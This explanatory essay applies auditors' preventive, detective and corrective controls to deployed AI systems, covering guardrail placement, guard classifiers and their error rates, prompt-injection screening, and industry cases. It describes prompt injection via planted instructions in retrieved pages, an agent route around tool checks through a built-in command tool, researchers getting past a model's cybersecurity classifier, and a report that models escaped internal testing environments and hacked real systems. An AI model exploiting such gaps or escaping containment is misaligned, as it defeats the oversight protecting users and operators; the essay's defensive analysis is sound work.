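# Preventive and detective safeguards for deployed AI systems

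## What auditors mean by preventive, detective and corrective controls

An organisation that deploys an AI system can use preventive safeguards to try to stop unwanted events and detective safeguards to find those that have already happened. For example, a bank with a customer-service assistant might block questions meant to obtain other people's account details (preventive) and search each night's conversations for answers that revealed them (detective). Both terms come from auditing, the independent examination of an organisation's accounts and procedures. Auditors often add a third term, corrective, for repairs made after someone finds a problem.

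Auditors call such a safeguard a control. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the international catalogue of security controls known as ISO/IEC 27002, defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, which includes policies and working practices as well as devices. It adds that a control may not always have its intended effect. *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives "control" as an example of a common term whose meaning depends on context. Senior managers mean the methods that keep a whole enterprise on course, while the owner of a computer system may mean a particular security measure.

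An organisation's controls together make up its internal control. The standard description for US federal agencies is *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the "Green Book" and published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. GAO describes internal control as a process that gives reasonable but not absolute assurance that an organisation will meet its objectives. Assurance can't be absolute because people make mistakes, managers override the rules, and two employees acting together can defeat a check that would have stopped either of them alone. Managers and staff run the controls, while auditors stay outside them and judge whether they exist where they should and whether they work. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026) treats this separation as the whole point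 of having auditors.

### Objectives, prevention and detection

Judging a control requires knowing what it is for. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard that auditors of US public companies use to examine controls over financial reporting, defines a control objective as "a specific target against which to evaluate the effectiveness of controls". In accounting, the target usually concerns one claim in the accounts, for example that the recorded sales really took place. The auditor then evaluates whether the company's controls would prevent a misstatement of that claim or detect it in time.

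An objective for an AI system can be just as narrow. For example, the assistant must not reveal one customer's balance to another. "Keep the assistant safe" is too vague, because two reviewers could read the same conversation and disagree about whether the control had failed. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27002* (2026), a commentary on the international catalogue of security controls, makes a similar complaint. It regrets the loss of the control objectives in the catalogue's British predecessor, BS 7799, which briefly explained what the controls were supposed to achieve. The catalogue's 2022 edition has "purposes" instead, which the commentary considers watered down and often self-serving.

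With an objective in hand, PCAOB sorts controls into two types. Preventive controls aim to stop errors or fraud that could lead to a misstatement. Detective controls aim to find errors or fraud that have already occurred. Effective internal control often combines the two. (An amended version of the standard takes effect on December 15, 2026, and leaves these definitions alone.)

GAO makes the same distinction and says the main difference is timing, meaning when the control acts within an organisation's operations. The same activity can therefore belong to either type. For example, an agency can compare an applicant's details with other databases before it pays a benefit, to prevent improper payments, or a month after paying, to detect them. GAO lists many examples of each type in an appendix, but warns that the sorting is only for illustration because an organisation can often use a listed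 activity in either way.

Whether a control comes before or after the unwanted event depends on what that event is, so whoever labels the control preventive or detective has to name the event first. Published examples do not always include it. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller describes an agency whose accounting staff compare the purchase order, the invoice and the record of what arrived before the agency pays a vendor. The office calls this comparison a detective control. That is right if the unwanted event is a false invoice or a short delivery, since that has already happened by the time the staff look. If the unwanted event is a wrong payment, the same comparison is preventive.

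### A payment made twice

Suppose a company's objective is to pay each genuine invoice exactly once. As a preventive control, a supervisor checks every invoice against the order and the delivery note before approving it for payment. The payment software then stalls just after sending a transfer to a supplier. A clerk assumes the transfer failed and sends it again. The company's books now show one payment, but two have left its bank account.

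At the end of the month, an accountant compares the books with the bank statement and finds the second transfer. This comparison, called a bank reconciliation, is a classic detective control. The company then has to get its money back from the supplier and stop the same thing from happening again, perhaps by making the software refuse a second transfer for an invoice number it has already paid. GAO recognises both as corrective action, which covers the event that occurred as well as the weakness in the process that led to it. The software change would also be a new preventive control.

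The timing of the reconciliation matters a great deal. If the accountant does it a year late and the supplier has gone bankrupt in the meantime, the company learns what went wrong but can't recover anything. For this reason, GAO makes the effectiveness of a detective control depend on how promptly the correction follows.

### Two usages of "corrective"

GAO's Green Book has no separate class for corrective controls. It defines a detective control as one that discovers an unintended event and corrects it in time. The White House budget office, OMB, also classes controls as preventive or detective. When OMB (2026) revised its circular on internal control in March 2026, it stressed to agencies that GAO's views do not bind the executive branch, but its definitions of the two types are nearly identical to GAO's. Its examples of preventive controls include background checks on employees and data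 encryption, and its examples of detective controls include inventory counts and the monitoring of computer logs. OMB's wording is slightly inconsistent, since the same sentence describes detective controls as correcting problems and as alerting managers so that the managers can correct them.

Other schemes treat corrective controls as a separate class. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller lists three types of control, and its examples of corrective controls are revised procedures, extra training and follow-up checks that the problem was fixed. According to IsecT, the international security catalogue tags each of its 93 controls as preventive, detective or corrective, and a control can have more than one of these tags. The tags show when a control acts, and a white paper on them by IsecT (2025) matches them to the time before, during and after an incident.

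That timeline differs a little from the auditors'. An auditor's detective control looks for an error that has already occurred, whereas a security team hopes to catch an intruder who is still inside the network. NIST also counts a warning of an attempted attack as detection, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Besides preventive, detective and corrective controls, it has two other types: deterrent controls, such as a login banner warning that the system is closely monitored, and compensating controls, which make up for a weakness in another control.

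Adding more classes does not make the boundaries between them clearer. The NIST guide's example of a corrective control is antivirus software that quarantines a suspicious file, and its example of a preventative control is a network divided into zones to contain an attack within one. A few lines later, the guide describes the antivirus software as making an incident less likely and the divided network as limiting the damage, which is nearly the reverse of what the labels suggest.

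The usages are easy to reconcile in practice, since everyone agrees that someone has to find the problem and someone has to repair both the damage and its cause. We can call the finding a detective control and the repair corrective action, as long as we keep GAO's point about speed. Even if a search finds many harmful answers, it is a poor detective control if it finds them too late for anyone to act on them.

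### Deficiencies in design and in operation

When a problem gets past the controls, auditors ask whether the deficiency is in design or in operation. The PCAOB describes a deficiency in design as one where a necessary control is missing, or where an existing control would not meet its objective even if it worked as planned. A deficiency in operation exists when a properly designed control does not run as designed, or when the person in charge of it lacks the authority or competence to perform it properly.

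The double payment came from a deficiency in design. The supervisor approved invoices, but the fault arose later, when the clerk resent the transfer, so even a careful supervisor could not have stopped it. If the accountant had signed off the reconciliation without opening the bank statement, that would have been a deficiency in operation. GAO also recognizes deficiencies in implementation, which would cover a company that wrote the duplicate-invoice rule into its manual but never switched it on in the software. The type of deficiency matters because it helps identify the remedy; training the supervisor, for example, would not stop the clerk from resending a transfer.

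The same questions apply to an AI system. If a filter checks what users type but not the files they upload, a harmful request inside a file will pass every time, even though the filter is working as designed. The flaw is in the design. If the filter also covers files but the software skips it whenever the servers are busy, the design is adequate but the filter does not operate reliably. An engineer who tests the filter when the servers are not busy will find the first flaw but may miss the second, so evidence of operating effectiveness has to come from a period of real use.

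A clean record is also weak evidence that a control works. The PCAOB tells auditors to test a control directly and forbids them to infer that it works from finding no misstatements. A company can have a serious weakness in its controls even if its accounts are correct. By the same reasoning, a month without a reported leak is little evidence that a bank's filter against leaks works. The filter may have worked, nobody may have tried to get past it, or leaks may have gone unreported.

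### The path of an exchange through an AI system

GAO divides the automated controls inside business software into input, processing and output controls, and this division is a reasonable starting point for AI systems too. A deployed AI system consists of a model and the ordinary software around it. The model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. The surrounding software assembles that text and passes on the model's output.

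For example, a customer might write to an online shop that a kettle arrived broken, ask for a refund and attach a photograph. The shop's software retrieves the refund policy and the customer's order, and combines this text with the message and the shop's standing instructions into one long input for the model, usually called a prompt. The model may output a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the software to do something, in this case to refund the price of the kettle. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next output. This loop can run many times before the customer sees a final answer. Meanwhile, the software logs the message, the retrieved text, the tool calls and the answer.

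A check can sit at any of these points, and its position determines what it can still change.

| Point in the exchange | What a check can look for | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| User's message and files | Forbidden requests, attempts to trick the model | Block, change or redirect the input |
| Retrieved text and tool results | Instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document or web page | Remove the passage before the model processes it |
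| Model's reply, before delivery | Harmful content, private data | Withhold the reply or cut it off |
| Tool call, before execution | Wrong amount, wrong recipient, missing permission | Stop the action or hold it for a person to approve |
| Log | Harmful replies and actions, patterns across many conversations | Raise an alarm and start corrective action |

Input guardrails are checks on what goes into the model, including retrieved text and tool results. Output monitoring is any inspection of what the model produces. It includes output filters, which run before delivery and can withhold content, and after-delivery monitoring, which works on the log.

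An output filter raises the same question as the New Jersey comparison of invoices. A filter that withholds a harmful reply is preventive if the unwanted event is a customer reading the reply, but detective if the unwanted event is the model producing it. Most harm to users begins when they receive the reply, so "preventive" is usually the more useful label. Many assistants display their replies a few words at a time, and a filter that cuts off a harmful reply halfway is only partly preventive, because the user has already been shown the first half.

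Engineers and auditors also use "monitoring" differently. An engineer who searches the log for harmful replies would call that monitoring. GAO would call it a control activity, because it deals with individual unwanted events, and would use "monitoring" to mean checking that the controls work. In GAO's example of a stock count, employees who reconcile the inventory and resolve each discrepancy are performing a control, and a manager who inspects the paperwork to see that they did it properly is monitoring.

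### Classifiers and their errors

Some of these checks are simple rules. The shop can cap refunds at the price of the order, and software will apply the cap the same way every time. It is harder to write a rule that identifies threatening messages or dangerous advice, so developers generally use a classifier for these. A classifier is a model that scores how likely a text or action is to belong to a category, such as harmful content. It flags anything that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. The developer separately decides whether the software then blocks the text, sends it to a human reviewer or only records the flag.

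A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when it flags something harmless, such as a cleaner's question about which household products are dangerous to mix. A missed case occurs when something harmful scores below the threshold, perhaps because the writer phrased the request indirectly. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the opposite. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the developer needs a better classifier or more information for it to work on.

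The auditors' distinction between design and operation is harder to apply to a classifier, which will miss some cases even when it runs exactly as its developers built it. A single miss therefore does not show that anything is broken. Reasonable assurance allows for some failures, and the organisation has to decide how many when it sets the objective. A classifier that misses more than that is deficient in design, even if it never goes offline.

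Auditors and engineers also mean different things by "precision". GAO uses it to mean how exactly a control prevents or detects its target event, so a check on each category of spending is normally more precise than a check on the total. Engineers use it to mean the share of a classifier's flags that are correct. A classifier that raises a single correct flag in a year has perfect precision in this sense, but may have missed nearly everything it was meant to detect.

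## Deciding which event to prevent and where to place each safeguard

A safeguard can prevent harm only if it finishes before the harm occurs, whether it checks the model's input or its output. An output check can finish in time to do this, and an input check can finish too late to do more than detect the harm, even though the input comes first.

OpenAI offers a toolkit for building agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling tools. *Guardrails*, part of the toolkit's documentation, describes two ways to run an input guardrail. In blocking mode, the guardrail finishes before the model starts, so a request that it flags never reaches the model. In parallel mode, the default, the guardrail and the model start together to save time. If the guardrail then flags the request, the software halts the run, but the model may already have called a tool.

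Suppose a customer tricks a shop's agent into issuing a refund. A guardrail needs a second to flag the customer's message, but the refund goes through in half a second. The guardrail detects the fraudulent refund but doesn't prevent it, even though it checks only the input. It may still prevent another event, such as the customer receiving the agent's final reply.

### One safeguard, several classes

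Once we have named the unwanted event, we classify each safeguard by whether it can still stop that event. In most rows of the table below, the control objective is that no user receives working instructions for breaking into someone else's email account. Several safeguards appear twice because their class changes with the event.

| Safeguard | What it checks | Unwanted event | Can it still stop the event? | Class |
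|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier that blocks | Input | User receives the instructions | Yes, if it flags the request | Preventive |
| Same classifier, only logging | Input | User receives the instructions | No | Detective, once someone acts on the log |
| Output filter that withholds a reply | Output | Model writes the instructions | No | Detective |
| Same filter | Output | User receives the instructions | Yes | Preventive |
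| Streaming filter that cuts in late | Output | User reads any part of them | No | Detective |
| Same filter | Output | User reads enough to use them | Yes, if the vital step comes after the cut | Preventive |
| Nightly log review | Both | User receives the instructions | No | Detective |
| Approval before a tool action | Output (the tool call) | Agent cancels the wrong order | Yes, if the reviewer notices | Preventive |
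| Account suspension | Neither | Misuse that staff have already found | No | Corrective |
| Same suspension | Neither | Further misuse from that account | Yes | Preventive |

The logging classifier is the easiest to misjudge because it can be as accurate as the one that blocks. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, describes an "annotate only" setting that labels harmful content and returns the labels to the customer's software without blocking anything. If that software discards every reply with a harmful label, the whole arrangement is preventive. If it only stores the labels, the arrangement is detective at best, and it is not a control if nobody looks at them.

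The right place for a check on a tool also depends on which event it should prevent. OpenAI's toolkit lets developers run a check after a tool has finished and replace the result before the model receives it. Such a check can keep hidden instructions on a fetched web page from reaching the model, but it runs too late to stop a tool from sending a payment.

Account suspension acts on a person's access, so it is neither an input safeguard nor an output safeguard. It is a corrective response to the misuse that led to it, and it is also preventive because it blocks the next attempt, unless the person opens another account.

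### Choosing the position

A team can decide where to put a safeguard by answering five questions in order: what the unwanted event is, whether anyone can undo it, how fast the harm spreads, whether the input reveals the user's intent, and how much delay users will accept. The early answers rule out some positions, and the later ones help the team choose among the rest.

The event to prevent should be something that happens to a person or a system. A team that starts from "the model produces bad text" will count a bad reply as a failure even when a safeguard withheld it. It also helps to list the events that no existing safeguard covers. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski suggest that legal and governance staff ask engineers which risks the guardrails leave out and what happens when the guardrails fail. These are good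 questions, though all three writers work for Luminos.AI, which sells AI governance products, and so have an interest in the answers.

Whether anyone can undo an event depends on its effects outside the computer. A bank can delete a message that revealed a customer's balance, but it can't make the recipient forget the figure. If the event is irreversible, a detective control may protect the next customer but can't help the one already affected. The team therefore needs a preventive control before the event, preferably at the last point that every route to the event passes through.

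If correction is possible, it matters how quickly the team finds and stops the problem. If an event happens *r* times an hour, and the team takes *d* hours to find the problem and another *c* hours to stop it, about *r* × (*d* + *c*) events will happen in that time. An agent that issues six wrong refunds an hour, with a nightly log review and a repair that takes an hour, could issue up to 6 × (24 + 1) = 150 of them. An alarm that sounds within ten minutes would cut this to about seven. Six of those would happen during the repair, so letting someone switch off refunds immediately would then help more than a faster alarm. This count understates the harm from a leaked password, because a single leak gets worse the longer it goes unnoticed.

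An input guardrail is a good choice only if the input contains signs of the coming harm. A request for help stealing a named person's password contains such signs, but a request to explain how password resets work could come from a thief, a student or someone locked out of their own account. A determined thief can also split a plan into many requests of the second kind. GAO notes a similar difficulty with fraud, which is hard to detect because the people who commit it try to conceal it. In other cases the user has no bad intent. If a user asks an agent to tidy up some old files and the agent deletes the wrong folder, the fault first appears in the tool call, so the check belongs there.

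Designers should consider delay last, when choosing between designs that already meet the objective. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking guardrails when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel ones when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. Microsoft offers a similar choice for replies displayed as the model writes them. By default, the service checks each chunk of text before sending it. With the asynchronous filter, it sends text immediately and checks it afterward. Microsoft's *Content streaming* advises customers to keep the default if their application can't take back text it has already displayed, and gives chatbots in regulated industries as an example. Taking text back is a corrective action, and it does not help if the user has already read or copied the text.

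A team can decide separately which safeguards make the system wait. It can run an input guardrail while the model drafts a reply, and still require approval before any tool that changes something runs. Most users would then notice no delay.

### Prevention first, with exceptions

GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls first, because these generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources and work well against fraud and improper payments. Managers should consider detective controls next, and may use both for one risk, particularly if the unwanted event is likely. If a preventive control would be better but managers can't implement it, which GAO expects to be rare, they should strengthen their detective controls and make them faster.

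The rule sets the order in which to consider the options, but it does not require an organisation to adopt every possible preventive control. GAO tells managers to prioritise prevention "where appropriate".

The exception is probably more common for AI systems than for government payments. For example, a lender's assistant might give slightly less helpful answers to applicants with foreign names. Each answer seems fine by itself, and the difference shows only when someone compares hundreds of them, so no filter that judges one reply at a time could prevent it. The lender can test for the difference before launch, but once the assistant is in use, the best available safeguard is detective. Under GAO's advice, the lender would compare answers more often, perhaps weekly instead of once a year.

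Burt and colleagues also give unintended discrimination as an example of what guardrails miss, along with medical or financial guidance that sounds plausible but is wrong. They argue that guardrails catch predefined categories of bad content and miss harm that depends on context. Their description focuses heavily on methods that need little compute, such as word lists. A good classifier can take more context into account and could plausibly catch some of the bad medical advice, but it would still miss the lender's problem if it checked each reply separately.

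### A cancelled order and a deleted photograph

Suppose a photo-printing company lets an agent handle customer requests. The agent can cancel print orders and delete photographs customers uploaded. The company doesn't want it to do either by mistake.

The company can restore a cancelled order at no cost until printing begins. OpenAI uses cancelling an order as its example of an action that pauses until a person approves it. If the agent cancels 1,000 orders a day, 20 of them by mistake, and each approval takes two minutes, staff would spend more than 33 hours a day on approvals to prevent those 20 mistakes.

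Under GAO's rule, the company still looks for prevention first, and a cheaper preventive control is to have the software refuse any cancellation unless the order belongs to the customer in the conversation. To catch the remaining mistakes, the company can email the customer immediately after a cancellation, with a button that restores the order. This is a detective control that relies on the customer to notice the mistake, and it works only if the customer reads the email before printing begins or can accept a late delivery. The company might therefore keep human approval for express orders.

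Deletion is different if the company holds no other copy. An email saying that the photographs are gone would alert the company to the mistake, but nobody could correct it. Approval is also more practical here, because if the agent proposes 30 deletions a day, checking them takes about an hour. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to deny destructive changes, to pause ambiguous or high-risk actions for a person's approval, and to stop the action if the review times out. The timeout rule would suit the photo company too, because it prevents a deletion from going ahead when nobody has reviewed it.

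The position of a check also determines what it can catch. In OpenAI's toolkit, an input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output guardrail runs only for the agent that gives the final answer. If the company's main agent hands storage tasks to a second agent, neither guardrail checks what passes between them. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that makes the change. An agent can still bypass that check if it has another way to make the same change. For example, the toolkit's checks on custom tools do not cover its built-in tool for running system commands, so an agent with that tool might be able to delete files without calling the company's own delete function.

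Suppose the company has to process thousands of deletions a night and can't review them. Under GAO's exception, it would strengthen detection. A fast alarm could stop a faulty run after ten customers have lost their photographs instead of 10,000, but those ten would not get them back. GAO's exception works well when an organisation can repair the damage, or when the main concern is how often the event recurs, but it offers little protection against a single irreversible loss.

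The company could instead change how deletion works. If the software moves photographs to a holding folder for 30 days before erasing them, a mistaken deletion becomes reversible and detection is useful again. Privacy law may limit how long the company can keep files that a customer has asked it to erase. The company could also remove the agent's delete function and leave deletion to staff.

### When no runtime safeguard is enough

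If no safeguard around a model is good enough, AI developers can hold the model back, restrict who uses it, or change what it can do.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has done the first two. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, and that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers will hold it back when something looks wrong. In a passage of the essay quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei reports that the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

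In auditors' terms, Anthropic found a design deficiency in a preventive control and temporarily replaced it with a much blunter one, withholding the model from the public. This prevents the public from misusing the model but also blocks legitimate use, and Amodei describes the delays as costly. The passage gives no figure for the standard the classifiers must reach, so outsiders cannot tell from it what would end the pause.

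Holding back a release does not prevent harm from a model's use inside the company. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments, and that some hacked into real systems. Anthropic also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

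The same essay describes another delay, which had a different purpose. Johnson's article says a model's release was delayed by six weeks, but *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage that applies the six weeks to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Better misuse classifiers would not stop a thief from copying those files.

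Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the files can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters. Baptista (2026) points out in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the developer is then less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. It also can't recall the files. Publication therefore removes most of the safeguards in the table above, along with GAO's fallback of stronger detection, so the developer has to do most of its prevention beforehand.

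The Chinese company Moonshot AI faced this problem in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model's skills. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's hacking ability rose as this training grew, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it. The company traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both before releasing the weights and kept the general coding tasks.

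Moonshot then measured the effect by giving the model the source code of real software, such as the Linux kernel, with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model had to exploit the flaw to run code of its own choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. The removal therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the gain since the older K3, which had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

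Whether that counts as success depends on the event Moonshot wanted to prevent. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says it succeeded, because K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's test, the removal also lowered the model's score from above to below the 85.7% scored by DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model. But if the unwanted event is someone using K3.1 Pro to break into a computer, the removal is a weak preventive control, because the model still solves four in five of the tasks and outsiders can train it further on the kind of material Moonshot removed.

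Removing the training data also makes the model less useful to defenders, because finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

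## Screening inputs before the model answers

A developer that runs its own model, instead of publishing the weights, can check every prompt before the model answers it. These input guardrails range from one-line rules to classifiers that are themselves language models. It makes sense to run the checks that use the least compute first, because a prompt that a rule has already blocked doesn't need to go through a classifier.

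An online pharmacy's assistant might answer questions about medicines, look up orders and request repeat prescriptions. Its guardrails should stop a stranger from obtaining a customer's prescriptions but shouldn't turn away a worried parent who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous.

### Rules, permissions and personal data

A fixed rule checks the input against a condition that a programmer wrote in advance. The pharmacy can reject files over a certain size, limit how many messages an account sends in an hour, or block messages that contain particular phrases. Rules based on single words work badly, though. A block on "overdose" would stop the parent as well as someone who intends harm.

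A permission check screens a request by who is asking rather than by what the message says. When a customer asks about an order, the software identifies the customer from the login, looks up who placed the order, and adds the details to the prompt only if they are the same person. The model can't reveal an order it never received, however persuasive the message is. But the check depends on the login and the permission records, so it won't stop a thief who has the customer's password.

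A search for personal data usually takes two passes. Software first looks for items with a fixed format, such as email addresses and payment card numbers. A formula determines the last digit of a card number from the others, so the software can discard most strings of digits that only look like card numbers. A trained model then looks for names and street addresses, which have no fixed format. The software replaces each item with a placeholder before sending the text to the main model, and it can put the real values back into the reply. Both passes are likely to miss details that identify a patient only in combination, such as a rare illness and the name of a small village.

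Guard models, which are language models trained as classifiers, also cover personal data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team. Its category for personal data covers the unauthorised disclosure of information such as medical records and passwords, so the classification depends on whether the disclosure was permitted. A message in which a customer gives their own address should pass, though the pharmacy may still want to mask the address.

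### Classifiers trained on labelled prompts

To train a classifier, developers collect prompts, label each one as harmful or harmless, and adjust a model until its outputs match the labels. The Qwen team used 1.19 million labelled samples, about two-fifths of them prompts and the rest responses. The team divided its safety policy into narrow topics and used language models to write prompts on each. It paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as questions about making a bomb and making a cake, so that the classifier would not treat innocent words as signs of danger. It then labelled the samples by a vote among several Qwen models and checked the results against a small human-labelled set.

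People disagree about the right label for some prompts. To find these, the team split the data in half, trained a strict classifier and a lenient one on each half, and ran both on the other half. Where the two disagreed, the team labelled the text "controversial". Organisations using the finished guard can treat controversial prompts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The team compared guards by F1, a score that is high only if precision and recall are both high:

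F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The largest Qwen3Guard model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, a public set of labelled prompts. But on a set from OpenAI, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The two sets define harmful prompts differently, so a high score partly reflects agreement with whoever wrote the labels.

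This also makes the headline result higher than a user should expect. The report's average of 90.0 over seven English sets uses the better mode for each set, but an organisation has to choose a mode before it sees its traffic. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of an earlier open guard, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B.

F1 also does not show whether a guard's errors are mostly missed harmful prompts or wrongly flagged harmless ones, so a buyer should ask for recall and the false positive rate separately. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a small guard built around prompts near the boundary between harmful and harmless. Its training data are meant to teach it to recognise intent rather than alarming words. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), the 0.8-billion-parameter version catches 90.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless ones. Its precision is 91.8%,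 but would be lower in traffic where harmful prompts are rarer than in the test.

Developers can make a guard's rate of missed harmful prompts or its rate of false alarms look small by letting the other grow. To account for this, *ExpGuard* (2026) measures recall at a fixed false positive rate, on prompts about finance, medicine and law. One older guard, Aegis-Guard-D, caught fewer than half of the harmful prompts when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless ones, and three-quarters when it allowed 5%. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards, reports that only a few kept both error rates low.

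| Guard | Source of the figures | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0, 0.8 billion parameters | *HaloGuard 2.0* | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| PolyGuard-8B | *TRACE* | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Aegis-Guard-D, stricter limit on false alarms | *ExpGuard* | 56.5% | 1% |
| Aegis-Guard-D, looser limit | *ExpGuard* | 24.6% | 5% |

The tests used different prompts, so readers can't use the table to rank the three guards. It does suggest that even a well-balanced open guard misses roughly one harmful prompt in ten.

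### Classifiers that read a written policy

A trained classifier has its policy built in, so changing the policy usually means retraining the model, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* points out. OpenAI's alternative is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that OpenAI trained them to reason from whatever policy the developer supplies. The developer's software sends the policy and the user's message together, and the model returns a label and its reasoning.

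*CourtGuard* (2026) reproduces a policy written for the smaller model. Its rule on specialised advice prohibits medical advice without a disclaimer and statements that a dangerous activity is safe, but allows general or educational information. The model returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The pharmacy could write a similar policy for requests. If staff found that it blocked parents' questions about children's doses, they could add a line to the allowed content that afternoon. They would still need to test the new wording, since people could pretend to be parents to use the exception.

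OpenAI recommends this kind of classifier when developers have too few examples to train one, when the subject is too subtle for a small model, or when good labels matter more than speed. In OpenAI's own tests, as TechInformed reports, both models applied several policies more accurately than the much more general gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI also conceded that classifiers trained on large labelled sets can do better on some complex risks. A comparison in *Exstill* (2026) is consistent with this. A trained guard with 4 billion parameters had a higher F1 than the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard on both prompts and responses, in English and five other languages.

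An organisation can combine the two approaches by running a small trained classifier on all traffic and sending only the uncertain cases to the slower model.

### Planted instructions in retrieved text

An attacker can influence a pharmacy's AI assistant without ever talking to it, by planting instructions in a web page that the assistant retrieves. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Screening software divides the retrieved text into passages, scores each one for signs that it addresses the model rather than a human reader, and removes the flagged passages before the model processes the rest. This is difficult because harmless documents often contain instructions too. A medicine leaflet tells the reader to take two tablets with food, and an article on computer security may quote an attack in order to warn about it.

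*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) tested several general-purpose guards on collections of injection attacks. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 caught 83% of the English attacks and 93% of the Russian ones, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 66% and 53%. Both typically took less than a tenth of a second, so screening every document would add little delay. But the collections contained only attacks, so a guard that flagged every document would have scored 100%.

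False alarms need a separate test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on harmless prompts containing words typical of injection attacks. IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%. Google's ShieldGemma flagged none, which is less impressive given that it also did poorly at finding harmful prompts in the Qwen team's comparison.

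Screening retrieved text can also confuse users, because they can trigger a block without typing anything objectionable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory.

### Choosing a response to a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to refuse the request. This suits clear cases, such as a request for another customer's prescriptions, but every false positive means a user is refused a legitimate request.

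The software can instead ask for clarification. If a customer asks for the largest safe dose of a medicine, the assistant might ask about the patient's age and other medicines before answering. This takes an honest customer a few seconds and may lead to a better answer. But customers can lie, so a plausible reply shouldn't unlock anything dangerous.

Stripping content works when the objectionable part can be separated from the rest, as with a card number or a planted instruction. It's riskier when the software cuts something the model needs. If a pharmacy's software removes a warning from a medicine leaflet because it was phrased as a command, it could cause the harm the pharmacy wants to avoid.

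Logging a flag without acting on it does not affect the user. This is useful in shadow mode, where a team tests a new guard on live traffic before letting it block inputs.

The last option is to send the request to a weaker model. The user still gets an answer, but from a model less able to help with anything dangerous.

### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker-model route

Anthropic used this option when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. If a classifier detects a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic chose broad classifiers to release the model sooner, and routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus.

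The control objective is to prevent attackers from getting dangerous help that only Fable could give. Diverting a request to Opus, the weaker model, meets that objective only if Opus's answer is much less dangerous. Diversion does not hinder an attacker who needs only what Opus can provide, although Opus has its own safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the broad setting as a "safety margin". The classifiers deliberately flag some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones, which means many of Fable's false positives are intended. Diverting flagged requests instead of blocking them makes this margin easier to accept, because a student whose biology question is flagged still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

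Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards within days of the launch, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Before restoring it on July 1, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

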